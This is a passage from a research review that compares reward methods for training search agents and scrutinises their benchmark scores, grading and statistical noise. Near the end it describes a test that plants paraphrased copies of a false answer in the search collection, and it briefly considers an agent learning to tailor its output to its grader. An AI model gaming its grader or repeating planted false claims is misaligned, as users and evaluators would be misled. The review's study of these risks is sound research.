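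A difference of less than about 1.8 points between two such averages could plausibly be due to chance in the choice of questions. None of the three differences in overall average reaches this threshold, although the threshold is somewhat lower in practice because both agents answer the same questions. Without Bamboogle, it falls to about 0.7 points. Search-R1's lead with the 4-billion-parameter model and CCS's lead with the 32-billion-parameter model are then both too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

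Scores also vary between training runs. An and colleagues give a single score for each agent and benchmark, but Yue and colleagues report standard deviations from additional experiments with Dr. Zero. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the standard deviation was 1.6 points on NQ, 3.0 on PopQA and 3.3 on Bamboogle. Given the reported deviations, the average across the seven benchmarks would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points if the benchmarks vary independently, and up to 1.8 if they rise and fall together. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the range is 0.6 to 1.1. If CCS and Search-R1 vary as much, repeating the experiment could easily reverse a lead of 0.5 or 1.3 points.

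CCS's deficit on 2WikiMultihopQA is the most consistent result in the table. Many questions in that dataset ask the agent to compare two people or films, for example by their dates. CCS rewards the agent for finding the dates but not for comparing them correctly, which could explain the deficit. This explanation is uncertain because the judge reads the final answer, yet training with it did no better than CCS on this benchmark for the two smaller models.

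#### A weak result for gold answers at 32 billion parameters

CCS's best result against Search-R1 is largely due to Search-R1's poor performance. The 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent, trained on gold answers, averaged 0.649, the same as the 4-billion-parameter agent. The smaller agent scored higher on all three single-hop benchmarks, including NQ (0.760 against 0.681) and PopQA (0.671 against 0.578).

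Training on gold answers lowered the larger model's average on single-hop questions from 0.737 to 0.713, while CCS raised it to 0.751. CCS's overall lead comes entirely from the three single-hop benchmarks, since Search-R1 was slightly ahead on the multi-hop ones. The 131% gain recovered therefore mostly reflects gold training harming a capable model, and only a small improvement by CCS on the same questions. A better-tuned Search-R1 might have avoided this harm.

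#### Scores that look wrong

Several scores in the comparison are hard to believe, and one of them determines which proxy is best with the largest model. The judge-trained 32-billion-parameter agent scored 0.556 on TriviaQA, while the untrained agent scored 0.881 and the other trained search agents scored between 0.870 and 0.896. The low score is surprising because the judge-trained agent tied with CCS for the best result on NQ, which is also a set of simple questions.

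On the six benchmarks other than TriviaQA, the judge-trained agent averaged 0.636 and CCS averaged 0.623. The judge-trained agent would have had the highest average of all methods for this model if it had scored above 0.819 on TriviaQA. An and colleagues report that CCS improved on the best competing proxy by 6.1% for this model, but that figure depends on the judge-trained agent's odd TriviaQA score. The printed average matches that score, so a misprint in one cell cannot be the whole explanation.

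The results for majority vote contain two more oddities:

- With the 7-billion-parameter model, the seven scores average 0.494, but the printed average is 0.544. The two would agree if the TriviaQA score were 0.852 instead of 0.500. The other trained search agents all scored at least 0.846 on TriviaQA, so the average is probably right and the single score wrong. If the single score is right after all, voting recovered only 6% of the gain.
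- With the 4-billion-parameter model, the MuSiQue score is 0.018, compared with 0.150 for the untrained agent. This could be a misplaced digit, but it could also be a real collapse, because a separate agent trained on votes for each benchmark. A score of 0.180 would raise the gain recovered from 63% to 71%.

Some Bamboogle scores also could not have come from a single complete run. Search-R1's 0.742 with the largest model would mean 92.75 correct answers out of 125 questions, and the judge's 0.731 would mean 91.4. These scores may be averages over several runs, or some questions may not have been graded.

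None of this affects the weak results for self-certainty, whose averages match the scores in their rows. The gap between CCS and the judge is also clear with the two smaller models, at 2.6 and 5.7 points. With the largest model, the ranking of CCS, the judge and Search-R1 is much less certain.

### Agents that write their own questions

CCS and Search-R1 trained on the same human-written questions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward fairly well. Dr. Zero and Dr. Free also have to produce the questions, so matching a gold-trained agent would be more impressive for them. Their training rewarded exact matches with synthetic answers, and the scores below also measure exact match. The two papers use different scores for Search-R1, so each agent is listed under the Search-R1 scores it was compared with.

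| Agent | 3B, single-hop | 3B, multi-hop | 3B, all seven | 7B, single-hop | 7B, multi-hop | 7B, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (for Dr. Zero) | 0.408 | 0.266 | 0.327 | 0.469 | 0.321 | 0.384 |
| Dr. Zero | 0.467 | 0.220 | 0.326 | 0.477 | 0.293 | 0.372 |
| Search-R1 (for Dr. Free) | 0.421 | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.467 | 0.325 | 0.385 |
| Dr. Free | 0.456 | 0.315 | 0.375 | 0.482 | 0.341 | 0.401 |

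#### Dr. Zero

Dr. Zero nearly matched Search-R1 overall, doing better on single-hop questions and worse on multi-hop ones. The smaller agent beat Search-R1 by a relative 22.9% on NQ and 18.4% on PopQA but trailed on all four multi-hop benchmarks. The larger agent was slightly ahead on the single-hop benchmarks and 2WikiMultihopQA, and behind on the other three multi-hop benchmarks. Dr. Zero achieved 99% of Search-R1's gain over Search-o1 with the smaller model and 93% with the larger. It achieved 98% and 85% of Search-R1's gain over RAG, which was the better untrained method with both models.

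The weakness on multi-hop questions fits the audit by Qian and colleagues, who found that most of the supposedly multi-hop questions they sampled from Dr. Zero could be answered from a single passage. Training mostly on such questions should make an agent good at single-passage lookups. The averages alone would not show this weakness, since large gains on three benchmarks can offset losses on four.

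The January 2026 text claims more than these scores support. Its abstract says that Dr. Zero "matches or surpasses fully supervised search agents", and its introduction mentions a lead of up to 14.1% on complex question-answering benchmarks. On the four multi-hop benchmarks, however, Dr. Zero leads Search-R1 only once, by 6.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA with the larger model. The results section's more cautious statement, that the larger agent reaches about 90% of Search-R1's multi-hop performance, fits the scores well.

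Even that one multi-hop lead depends on which reported Search-R1 score is used. Dr. Zero scored 0.347 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Yue and colleagues list 0.326 for the larger Search-R1 agent, which puts Dr. Zero 2.1 points ahead, but Qian and colleagues list 0.414, which puts it 6.7 points behind. Yue and colleagues mark the lead as statistically significant, but they give a standard deviation only for Dr. Zero and a single score for Search-R1, so their test does not account for variation between Search-R1 training runs.

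The larger Dr. Zero agent's score also comes from its second round of training. Its score was lower after the third round, and using that score would double the gap to Search-R1 from 1.2 to 2.4 points. Picking the better round by benchmark score requires gold answers, so someone without them could not have known when to stop.

On these benchmarks, an agent gains more from being able to search than from training on gold answers. Yue and colleagues report results for models trained by reinforcement learning on gold answers but without a search engine. The smaller model averaged 0.224 and the larger 0.271, each about 10 points below Dr. Zero at the same size.

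#### Dr. Free

Dr. Free has the strongest result against Search-R1. Its 3-billion-parameter agent beat Search-R1 on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 5.0 points, or 4.6 without Bamboogle. That lead is well beyond the variation between runs that Yue and colleagues measured for Dr. Zero at the same size. The largest leads were on Bamboogle (8.0 points), 2WikiMultihopQA (7.1) and MuSiQue (6.9), where Dr. Zero had scored lower than Search-R1.

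With 7 billion parameters, Dr. Free's lead over Search-R1 shrank to 1.6 points, or 0.9 without Bamboogle. It tied on TriviaQA and trailed by 2.5 points on 2WikiMultihopQA. Qian and colleagues copied the Search-R1 scores from an earlier paper instead of training the agent themselves, so small differences in the test setup could account for a lead this small.

The Search-R1 scores in the table come from agents that started from instruction-tuned models. Jin and colleagues also trained a stronger 7-billion-parameter agent from the base model. It averaged 0.431, which is 3.0 points above Dr. Free and 5.9 above Dr. Zero. At 3 billion parameters, starting from the base model gave a weaker agent, which averaged 0.303, so Dr. Free leads at that size whichever model Search-R1 starts from. The best exact-match average therefore came from training on gold answers at 7 billion parameters and from Dr.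 Free at 3 billion.

### Self-play under a single judge

Lu and colleagues designed Search Self-play to train new agents and to improve agents that had already learned to search. Wu and colleagues tested both uses. Their results include Search-R1, which they used as a starting point for further training, so it can be compared with self-play agents under the same grading. They counted exact matches as correct and had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge the remaining answers. The table shows averages over the seven benchmarks in percent, with the gain recovered in brackets.

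| Agent | Accuracy with the judge | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 39.4 | 30.2 |
| Dr. Zero | 45.1 (44%) | not reported |
| Search Self-play | 47.1 (59%) | 35.5 (39%) |
| Knowledge-graph paths | 49.5 (77%) | 35.8 (41%) |
| Search-R1 | 52.5 | 43.8 |

These results are much less favourable to self-generated questions. Dr. Zero trails Search-R1 by 7.4 points, compared with 1.2 points in its own paper. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of Search-R1 agent. The one used here averages 43.8% exact match, close to the 43.1% that Jin and colleagues reported for the agent they trained from the base model, so Wu and colleagues probably used that stronger agent.

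If the Search-R1 score comes from an agent trained from the base model, its gain should be measured from the untrained base model, not the instruction-tuned one. Wu and colleagues also trained self-play agents from the base model, which scored 21.7% before training. Measured from that score, Search Self-play recovered 75% of Search-R1's gain, and the version with knowledge-graph paths recovered 90%. Search-R1 still scored about three points higher than the best self-play agent.

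The gap to Search-R1 is much wider in exact match, at 8.0 points for the version with knowledge-graph paths and 8.3 for ordinary Search Self-play. Training on exact match with gold answers teaches an agent how the benchmarks word their answers as well as how to search. Search Self-play's reward comes from a judge that accepts other wordings, so it doesn't train the agent to match the benchmarks' wording.

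Almost all the scores in this comparison are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests that each benchmark except Bamboogle contributed 500 questions. If so, two averages could differ by about 2.6 points just because of which questions were chosen. Search-R1's lead over the version with knowledge-graph paths is only slightly larger than that, but its leads over Search Self-play and Dr. Zero are clearly larger.

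Scores also vary widely among gold-trained agents, so a gold-free agent can beat one gold-trained agent and lose to another. Wu and colleagues included ZeroSearch, which learns from NQ and HotpotQA answers while a language model imitates the search engine. It averaged 42.7%, nearly 10 points below Search-R1 and below all three gold-free agents in the table.

#### Self-play after gold training

Self-play also improved agents that had already trained on gold answers. Further training with Search Self-play raised Search-R1's average from 52.5% to 54.4%, and the version with knowledge-graph paths raised it to 55.2%. The largest gain was 5.2 points, on 2WikiMultihopQA, while NQ improved by 0.2 points. ZeroSearch's average rose from 42.7% to 45.2% with Search Self-play and to 45.8% with the knowledge-graph version.

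This is useful for an organisation that has some gold answers but not enough. The experiment does not show that self-play is better than more gold supervision, because it did not include an agent that continued training on gold answers for the same number of steps. Search-R1 had presumably already learned much of what it could from NQ and HotpotQA, but such a control would have shown whether this was true.

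Self-play also taught the agent to write valid questions, which gold training mostly had not. Wu and colleagues had four models write questions from the same 10,000 starting entities and checked their validity. The pass rate was 13.9% for the untrained model and 22.3% for Search-R1, but 55.4% after further training with Search Self-play and 61.8% with knowledge-graph paths. A new agent trained on Search-R1's questions did slightly worse on HotpotQA than one trained on the untrained model's questions. Being good at answering questions evidently does not make a model good at writing them, and the seven benchmarks measure only answering.

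### Open-ended research reports

An and colleagues also tested two of their models on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research requests that call for long, evidence-backed reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports against its detailed criteria. In relative terms, CCS beat Search-R1 by 14.5% with the 7-billion-parameter model and 19.5% with the 4-billion-parameter model.

The published percentages all compare CCS with another agent. Converting them so that the untrained agent scores 100 shows the effect of each kind of training.

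| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (Search-o1) | 100 | 100 |
| Gold answers (Search-R1) | 94 | 100 |
| Self-certainty (RLIF) | 92 | 95 |
| Judge | 98 | 111 |
| Reconstruction (CCS) | 108 | 120 |

Training on gold answers did not improve the agents' reports. It made one model about 6% worse and left the other practically unchanged, although it had raised the same models' benchmark averages by 11.5 and 28.5 points. With no gain from gold answers, the share of it that CCS recovers is meaningless for reports. Much of CCS's lead over Search-R1 with the 7-billion-parameter model comes from Search-R1 doing worse than the untrained agent, while CCS did 8% better.

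Search-R1's result is unsurprising because exact match favours short answers, so training discourages the explanations and supporting detail that the report criteria give credit for. CCS does not push the agent towards short final answers, and an agent that has learned to gather all the evidence for a question has more material for a report. The judge reward has some of the same advantages, which may be why the agent trained with it came second among the trained agents with both models.

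The agents trained on NQ and HotpotQA questions, with at most 512 tokens per step and no more than four actions, and none trained on writing reports. The gains from CCS therefore show that some of what the agents learned from it carried over to report writing, but not how it compares with training designed for reports, such as DR Tulu's.

The relative percentages also don't show how good the reports were. An improvement of 20% could mean a rise from 10 to 12 points out of 100 or from 50 to 60. An and colleagues left majority vote out of this test, since long reports rarely match. They also did not test the 32-billion-parameter model, which was already the strongest searcher of the three before training.

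## What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

Proxy-trained agents can match gold-trained ones because the proxy works, or because some other difference in the experiment favored one of them. The published comparisons differ in grading, the strength of the gold-trained baseline, and how much human input remains. Each of these differences can change a score by more than the 0.5 to 1.3 points that separate CCS from Search-R1.

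### Two scores for one baseline

Search-R1 trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averages 0.601 in the comparison by An and colleagues and 0.384 in the one by Yue and colleagues. Both agents were trained with exact-match rewards on NQ and HotpotQA, but they were tested under different conditions.

| | An and colleagues | Yue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1's average | 0.601 | 0.384 |
| Grading | Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the gold answer | Exact match |
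| Results per query | Up to 10 snippets | 3 passages |
| Agents' search engine | Not named | E5, an embedding model, over Wikipedia |
| Untrained RAG | 0.465 | 0.304 |

Both RAG systems in the last row use E5 over Wikipedia without any training, yet their scores differ by 16.1 points. Differences in grading and the number of passages therefore probably account for most of the 21.7-point gap between the two Search-R1 scores.

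How much a judge model improves on string matching depends on the kind of answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) examined sampled answers to questions about people's spouses. Of the answers that a judge model accepted, 669 matched the gold string and 2,887 did not. People checked 135 of the non-matching answers and found 129 correct, so exact match missed about four fifths of the correct answers. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) also concludes that string matching underestimates models' performance. But on the tightly specified property questions of *ReCoQA* (2026), string matching and a judge differed by at most 0.31 points for four models. The judge rejected some correct lists because their items were in a different order, and it accepted lists as answers to questions that asked for a number.

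The choice of grader matters because it raises some agents' scores more than others. In the self-play comparison by Wu and colleagues, switching from exact match to a judge added 8.7 points for Search-R1, 11.6 for Search Self-play and 13.7 for the version with knowledge-graph paths. Judge grading thus favours agents that never learned the benchmarks' wording, which probably includes CCS. It is arguably the fairer test, since few users care whether an answer reads "McComb, MS" or "McComb, Mississippi". An and colleagues could easily measure the effect by also grading their agents' saved answers with exact match.

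Gemini 2.5 Flash also served as both the reconstructor that computed CCS's reward and the grader of the final test. An agent that learned to tailor its output to Gemini would have an unfair advantage. The risk seems small, because the reconstructor never receives the final answer and the grader receives none of the search. Grading the same answers with an unrelated model would show whether the agent had this advantage.

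### A gold reward that fits the grader

The Search-R1 agents in the comparison by An and colleagues were trained with a stricter grader than the one used to test them. In training, a correct answer worded differently from the gold answer earned zero, even though the judge used for testing would have accepted it. Using the judge's comparison with the gold answer as the training reward would remove this mismatch. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains its search agents with such a reward. An exact match earns 1, and DeepSeek-V3.1 compares any other answer with the gold answer and awards 0 or 1. An and colleagues did not include an agent trained this way.

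The closest evidence comes from *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B agents on either exact match or F1 and graded each agent on both. F1 gives partial credit for words that the answer shares with the gold answer.

| Reward during training | Average exact match | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
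| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 |

The agent trained on F1 did worse than the one trained on exact match, even when both were scored on F1. Missing and wrong answers both earn zero reward, and as training collapsed, the F1 agent increasingly gave no answer. Subtracting 0.1 from the reward when the agent skipped searching, and another 0.1 when it gave no answer, fixed the problem. With these penalties, training on F1 beat training on exact match by 2.9 F1 points.

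A gain of that size would put Search-R1 ahead of CCS on all three models in the comparison by An and colleagues. F1 is not a judge model, so the gain might not carry over. But the result shows that matching the reward to the grader can matter, and that it takes some care.

### Weak and strong opponents

The supervised fine-tuning baseline in the same comparison never learns to search and is easy to beat. An and colleagues compressed the model to four bits per parameter and trained only small added matrices, for a single pass through the data. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 17 points below the same model using RAG with no training. A stronger supervised baseline would train the model to imitate complete search trajectories that ended in correct answers.

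Unlike the agents trained with other proxies, the majority-vote agents trained on the test questions. Seeing the questions in advance should help, but it also means a lot of repetition on small benchmarks. With 300 steps and a batch size of 512, the majority-vote agent would have seen each of Bamboogle's 125 questions about 1,200 times, or about 250 times if the batch size counts rollouts. It is hard to guess whether training on the test questions helped or hurt majority vote overall. Training its agents on NQ and HotpotQA instead would make the comparison fair.

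Search-R1 is a much better baseline, but it dates from early 2025 and gold-trained agents have improved since. Xu and colleagues changed only its prompt, reward and training algorithm. Their prompt lets the agent search and answer without first writing out its reasoning, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.403 to 0.422. The full version, Search-R1++, also uses the penalised F1 reward and REINFORCE, and reached 0.442. *Search-P1* (2026) adds a reward for the path the search takes. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tests seven released agents on one search setup, including AutoRefine, which is also gold-trained.

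| Gold-trained agent, 7 billion parameters | Average | Search-R1 in the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1++ | 0.442 | 0.403 |
| Search-P1 | 0.473 | 0.396 |
| AutoRefine (base model) | 0.447 | 0.384 |

The Search-R1 scores in Search-P1's table are the published exact-match scores of the GRPO version, so Search-P1's lead over them is meaningful only if its own answers were also graded by exact match.

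All three agents score well above Dr. Free's 0.401 at this size. At 3 billion parameters, Dr. Free averages 0.375, ahead of Search-R1++ at 0.331 but behind Search-P1 at 0.415. The papers' setups differ somewhat, but these comparisons suggest that Dr. Free's lead over Search-R1 does not extend to the best gold-trained agents at either size. For the smaller model, the only evidence is Search-P1's score, which depends on how strict its grading was. Search-R1++ and Search-P1 both appeared in February 2026, two months before CCS, but An and colleagues used only Search-R1 as a gold-trained search agent.

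Even the format of the search command affects the score. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an exact-match reward, using two formats. The agent averaged 39.6% on five benchmarks with Search-R1's markers and 45.2% with the tool-calling format the model had already learned.

More detailed gold rewards are less certain to help. In three of five settings in the same study, plain exact match beat three methods that also reward individual search steps. But *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports better overall performance from rewarding intermediate retrieval steps under matched training conditions.

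Many of these improvements would probably help proxy-trained agents too, because a better prompt or search format doesn't require gold answers. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train both agents with the best available recipe and vary only the reward.

### Training questions without evidence

The document collection may also handicap gold-trained agents. Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 Wikipedia copy used in most of this research lacks 295,331 of the supporting documents for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Of the 9,000 questions in their training set, 3,321 lacked evidence the agent needed.

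These questions can harm training only when some rollouts succeed and others fail, since five equal rewards give GRPO no training signal. Search-R1 answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, presumably from memory, and 831 of those correctly in every rollout. On the other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, the reward separated lucky or well-remembered guesses from the rest, so the agent learned little about searching.

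Adding the missing documents before training raised exact match by 2 to 6 points, depending on the method. When the researchers removed the unanswerable questions instead, agents trained on the two collections performed almost the same.

This probably favours agents that write their own questions. Dr. Zero starts each question from a passage in the collection, so the collection always contains at least the starting evidence, while Search-R1 trains on HotpotQA questions that may have no evidence there. Part of Dr. Zero's apparent parity could therefore come from better-matched questions. CCS might also cope better, because its reconstructor should reject a search that found no evidence even if the agent guesses the right answer. The effect on CCS depends on its search engine, which is unnamed and may not have had the same gaps. Retraining Search-R1 only on questions that its collection can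 answer would show how much of each result is due to missing evidence.

### Human input that remains

The methods called free of gold supervision still rely on different amounts of human help. The table shows which of the inputs listed earlier are used by each method that has been compared with Search-R1. All of these methods also need a document collection, and nearly all the agents started from models already trained on human examples to follow instructions.

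| Method | Human-written questions | Given answers | Other models | Written rules or structured data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Those of each test set | None | None | None |
| Self-certainty | NQ and HotpotQA | None | None | None |
| Constitutional Judge | NQ and HotpotQA | None | Judge model | Three grading dimensions |
| CCS | NQ and HotpotQA | None | Gemini 2.5 Flash, an embedding model and a name recogniser | Rules for rejecting a search |
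| Search Self-play | None | 50,000 from public training sets | A 32-billion-parameter model checks questions | Filtering rules |
| Knowledge-graph paths | None | From the same training sets | The same checker | Wikidata |
| Dr. Zero | None | None | None | Question-writing instructions and a set mix of hops |
| Dr. Free | None | From Wikidata | None | Wikidata and a list of suitable relations |

Apart from the two rewards that depend on existing questions, Dr. Zero needs the least supervision. CCS needs the strongest outside model. It also gets less obvious supervision from its name recogniser, which was trained on text in which people had marked the names.

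Researchers may also use gold answers when they choose settings. Yue and colleagues tried three mixes of one- to four-hop questions and adopted the one with the highest average score on the seven benchmarks. The choice mattered little here, since the mixes differed by only 0.4 points for the larger model and 1.2 for the smaller. But someone with no verified answers would have had to choose without those scores. A fairer comparison would fix such settings in advance, or choose them using a small set of questions with verified answers and count that set as supervision.

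### Random rewards, repeated runs and prior knowledge

Qwen models can improve in mathematics even with random rewards, so a proxy reward for search agents should have to beat both a random reward and one that checks only the format. The comparisons by An and colleagues and by Yue and colleagues used only Qwen models and included neither control. DR Tulu tested a random reward for report-writing agents and found that it performed worse than the paper's rubrics.

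A format reward could have a real effect on search agents, because an agent that formats its query incorrectly gets no results. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found that adding a format reward to exact match made training converge faster. It attributes the benefit for base models to their weakness at following the instructions for calling a search engine.

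A format-only control would be most informative for Qwen3-4B, whose untrained agent did worse than the same model with a single automatic search. If a format-only reward raised the agent just to the level of that single-search baseline, it would recover 34% of Search-R1's gain. Some of the 63% to 95% that the proxy rewards recovered with this model might then have little to do with how well they measure search quality.

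Repeated training runs are also rare. Zhao and colleagues averaged four sampled answers per question, which reduces the random variation from sampling answers but not the variation between training runs. Repeating every experiment would be expensive, but three runs each of CCS and Search-R1 on the 7-billion-parameter model would cover the most important comparison.

#### What the model already knew

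A benchmark score reflects both the information an agent retrieved and the facts its model stored in training. Cheng and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answers 14% of held-out NQ questions correctly without retrieval. Larger models store more facts, and a single attempt at each question does not reveal all of them.

In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write both the search queries and the search results from memory. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With 1,024 attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached 81.2% on TriviaQA and 87.2% on Bamboogle, where it scored only about 35% with one attempt. Some of the 1,024 attempts will be lucky guesses, so the scores from them are better read as an upper limit on what the model knows than as an estimate. They still suggest that training could raise scores on these benchmarks by making the model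 better at recalling facts, without improving its searching.

Training on gold answers does seem to improve recall. In the exact-match scores listed by Yue and colleagues, reinforcement learning on gold answers without a search engine raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.181 to 0.271, though some of that gain may come from learning how the benchmarks word their answers. Either way, part of Search-R1's improvement may be unrelated to search. CCS gives no reward for recall, so it could have taught searching better than its near-equal accuracy suggests.

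An and colleagues tested untrained models without search, but one result is odd. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 11.1% on TriviaQA with a lenient judge, compared with 40.8% by exact match in the table by Yue and colleagues. A lenient judge should rarely give a lower score than exact match, so the prompt or answer processing may have been at fault. A better test would be to switch off the search engine for the trained agents and measure how much of their accuracy remains.

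### Agents that no longer abstain

Accuracy penalizes a wrong answer and "I don't know" equally, although the difference matters a great deal to a hospital or a law firm. Training on exact match also makes agents much less likely to abstain.

Yang, Zeng and Li took questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and hid the passages containing the answer. They checked the top 30 search results for up to four rounds, until no related passage gave the answer away. The prompt allowed the agent to abstain, and untrained Qwen2.5-7B did so on 47% of these questions. After at most 100 steps of training with the Search-R1 recipe, it abstained on between 3% and 14% of them in three runs.

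The reward explains the change. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the agent has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 0.25, the agent should answer only if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. Exact match sets λ to zero, so any guess with some chance of success beats abstaining.

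However, the untrained model was not especially good at recognising missing evidence. All the models tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so training mostly removed a general reluctance to answer. That reluctance is useful when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, but it makes the untrained model look worse in benchmark comparisons.

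On the seven standard benchmarks, for example, the untrained model answered 28.8% of all questions correctly and Search-R1 answered 38.4%. Of the questions each chose to answer, the untrained model got 41.1% right and Search-R1, which almost never abstained, got 38.4%. When Search-R1 was given the same permission to abstain as the untrained model, it got 34.3% of all questions right and 44.0% of those it answered. Gold training therefore did improve the agent, but roughly 4 of the 9.6 points it gained came from answering questions it would otherwise have declined.

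#### Would proxy rewards do better?

Yang and colleagues tested seven released agents, none of which was trained with rewards based on votes, confidence or question reconstruction. The claims that follow are therefore inferred from how those rewards work.

Dr. Zero's solver trains on exact match with synthetic answers, so it has the same incentive to guess as Search-R1. Majority vote might instead encourage abstaining. If two of five rollouts abstain and the other three give three different answers, abstention wins the vote, assuming it counts as an answer. Each abstaining rollout would then get an advantage of +1.22, and the agent could learn to abstain on hard questions that it might have answered with more searching.

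CCS removes the final answer before computing the reward, so it neither rewards nor penalises abstention directly. If the evidence is missing, the reconstructor should reject all five searches, leaving little difference in reward to learn from. My best guess is that CCS preserves more of the original model's caution than exact match does. A judge's effect depends on its criteria, and it would be easy to add a criterion that rewards abstaining when the search found no evidence.

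With GRPO, even a small penalty for wrong answers can make an agent abstain too often. If one rollout abstains and four are wrong, dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstaining rollout an advantage of +2.0 and the others −0.5, whatever the size of the penalty. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, this drove abstention on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. Yang and colleagues therefore drop the division in their training method, EchoSpec. EchoSpec agents abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was hidden and 27.8% when it was available. But the method requires knowing which passage contains the answer, and that is more supervision than a gold answer provides.

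#### Many copies of one false claim

In the same experiments, the researchers tested the effect of repeating a false claim by adding eight paraphrased copies of a wrong answer to the collection, leaving the true passage in place. Search-R1 switched to the wrong answer on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 61% for the untrained model. It also searched less, averaging 1.89 queries per question instead of 2.49, because it tended to stop once a passage stated an answer.

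With eight copies present, agents that retrieved the true passage gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% for agents that missed it. The main weakness was therefore that agents stopped searching too early, a fault that a reward for better searching ought to correct.

Most proxies would be poor at training agents to keep searching past copies of a false page, because agreement, confidence and question reconstruction can all score a false page as highly as a true one. The cross-source grounding reward is more promising because it gives little credit for several pages that share a single origin, but its developers tested it only with fixed search results. Running the EchoSpec tests on agents trained with each proxy would show whether any of them learn to do this.
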